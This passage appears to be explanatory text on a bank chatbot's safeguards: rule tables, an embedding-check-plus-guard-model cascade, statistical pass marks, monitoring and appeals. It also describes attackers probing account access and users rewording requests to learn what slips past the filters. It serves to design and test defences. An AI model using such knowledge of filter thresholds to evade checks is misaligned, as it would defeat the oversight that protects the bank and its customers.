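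Suppose this bank gets 10,000 requests a day, of which ten ask for personal investment advice. It could start with these rules and tests.

| Rule | Enforced by | Response | Test to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reveal "Project Kestrel" | Blocklist on answers | Mask the name | All of 200 answers with varied capitals and spacing masked |
| Keep card numbers out of the logs | Sixteen-digit pattern and Luhn formula, on questions | Replace the digits with a placeholder | 200 valid numbers replaced, 200 references that fail the formula left alone |
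| Show customers only their own accounts | Database permissions | Return no record | No success from 20 test accounts |
| Give no personal investment advice | Embedding check, then guard model, on questions | Fixed reply with an adviser's number | At least 280 of 300 requests for advice blocked, and at most 12 wrong blocks in 20,000 ordinary questions |
| Decline politely and keep to the bank's products | System prompt | The model's own reply | Staff read 100 answers |

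The bank sets the embedding check's threshold by scoring 10,000 past questions and choosing the value that 500 of them reach, so the check passes 5% of them on to the guard model. The check should embed each message together with the previous one, because a follow-up such as "And is now a good time?" doesn't name its subject. The guard model gets the whole conversation and a written policy, and blocks the message if it finds a request for advice.

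The pass marks are stricter than 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, to allow for chance. If the system blocks 280 of the 300, the bank can be about 95% confident that the true recall is at least 90%. If it wrongly blocks 12 of 20,000 questions, the bank can be equally confident that the true false positive rate is below 0.1%. Two days of traffic supply the 20,000 questions, and staff only have to read the few that the system blocked.

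At 10,000 requests a day, a cascade saves too little GPU time to justify using one for that reason alone. Running the guard model on every request would take about 43 minutes of GPU time a day, compared with eight for the cascade. The embedding check is worth keeping only if it reduces wrong blocks, so the bank should also test the guard model alone. If the guard model passes, the bank can drop the embedding check and won't have to maintain it.

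The system prompt gives some protection when the filters miss a request. If the cascade lets through 5% of requests for advice and the model declines 80% of those, 1% get advice. If the requests that get past the filters also tend to get past the model, as many as 5% could get advice.

The customers' accounts need a harder test than the rest because a determined attacker would target them. Someone who knows the whole system should spend a few days trying to reach another customer's records, adjusting the attack after each failure.

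The bank also needs a second model that has already passed the same tests. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, the cloud company Vercel had to withdraw it too. In *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*, Vercel told customers that it didn't know if or when the model would return.

#### Signs that a check is failing

At the rates above, the bank would block about 9.5 requests for advice and 5 harmless questions a day, or roughly 100 a week. Chance alone would rarely take a week's total below 70 or above 130. News of a market crash or the launch of a product with "gold" in its name might cause a rise. A fall might mean that a software update has disconnected the check. The bank can detect this within the hour by regularly sending a test request that the check should block.

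Appeals help the bank find wrong blocks. If one wrongly blocked customer in ten appeals, the bank should expect three or four appeals a week. If it received ten in a week, it would have reason to check what the blocked questions have in common. The share of appeals that staff uphold also matters, because a rise in appeals against correct blocks suggests that the fixed reply is unclear.

Customers won't complain about receiving advice they asked for, so appeals don't reveal the requests that the filters missed. Reading random questions reveals few of them. If the filters miss one request for advice in every 20,000 questions, or one every two days, staff who read 300 random questions a week would find one about every 67 weeks. They should instead read the questions that scored just below the embedding check's threshold and those that the guard model only narrowly allowed.

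Repeated near-misses from one account are also a warning, because the customer may be rewording a request to find out what gets through. If 1% of harmless questions scored just below the threshold and the scores were independent, only about one in 8,800 customers who asked ten harmless questions would have three or more in that band. But a customer who really wants to know about gold storage fees could produce the same pattern, so a member of staff should read the conversation before anyone restricts the account.
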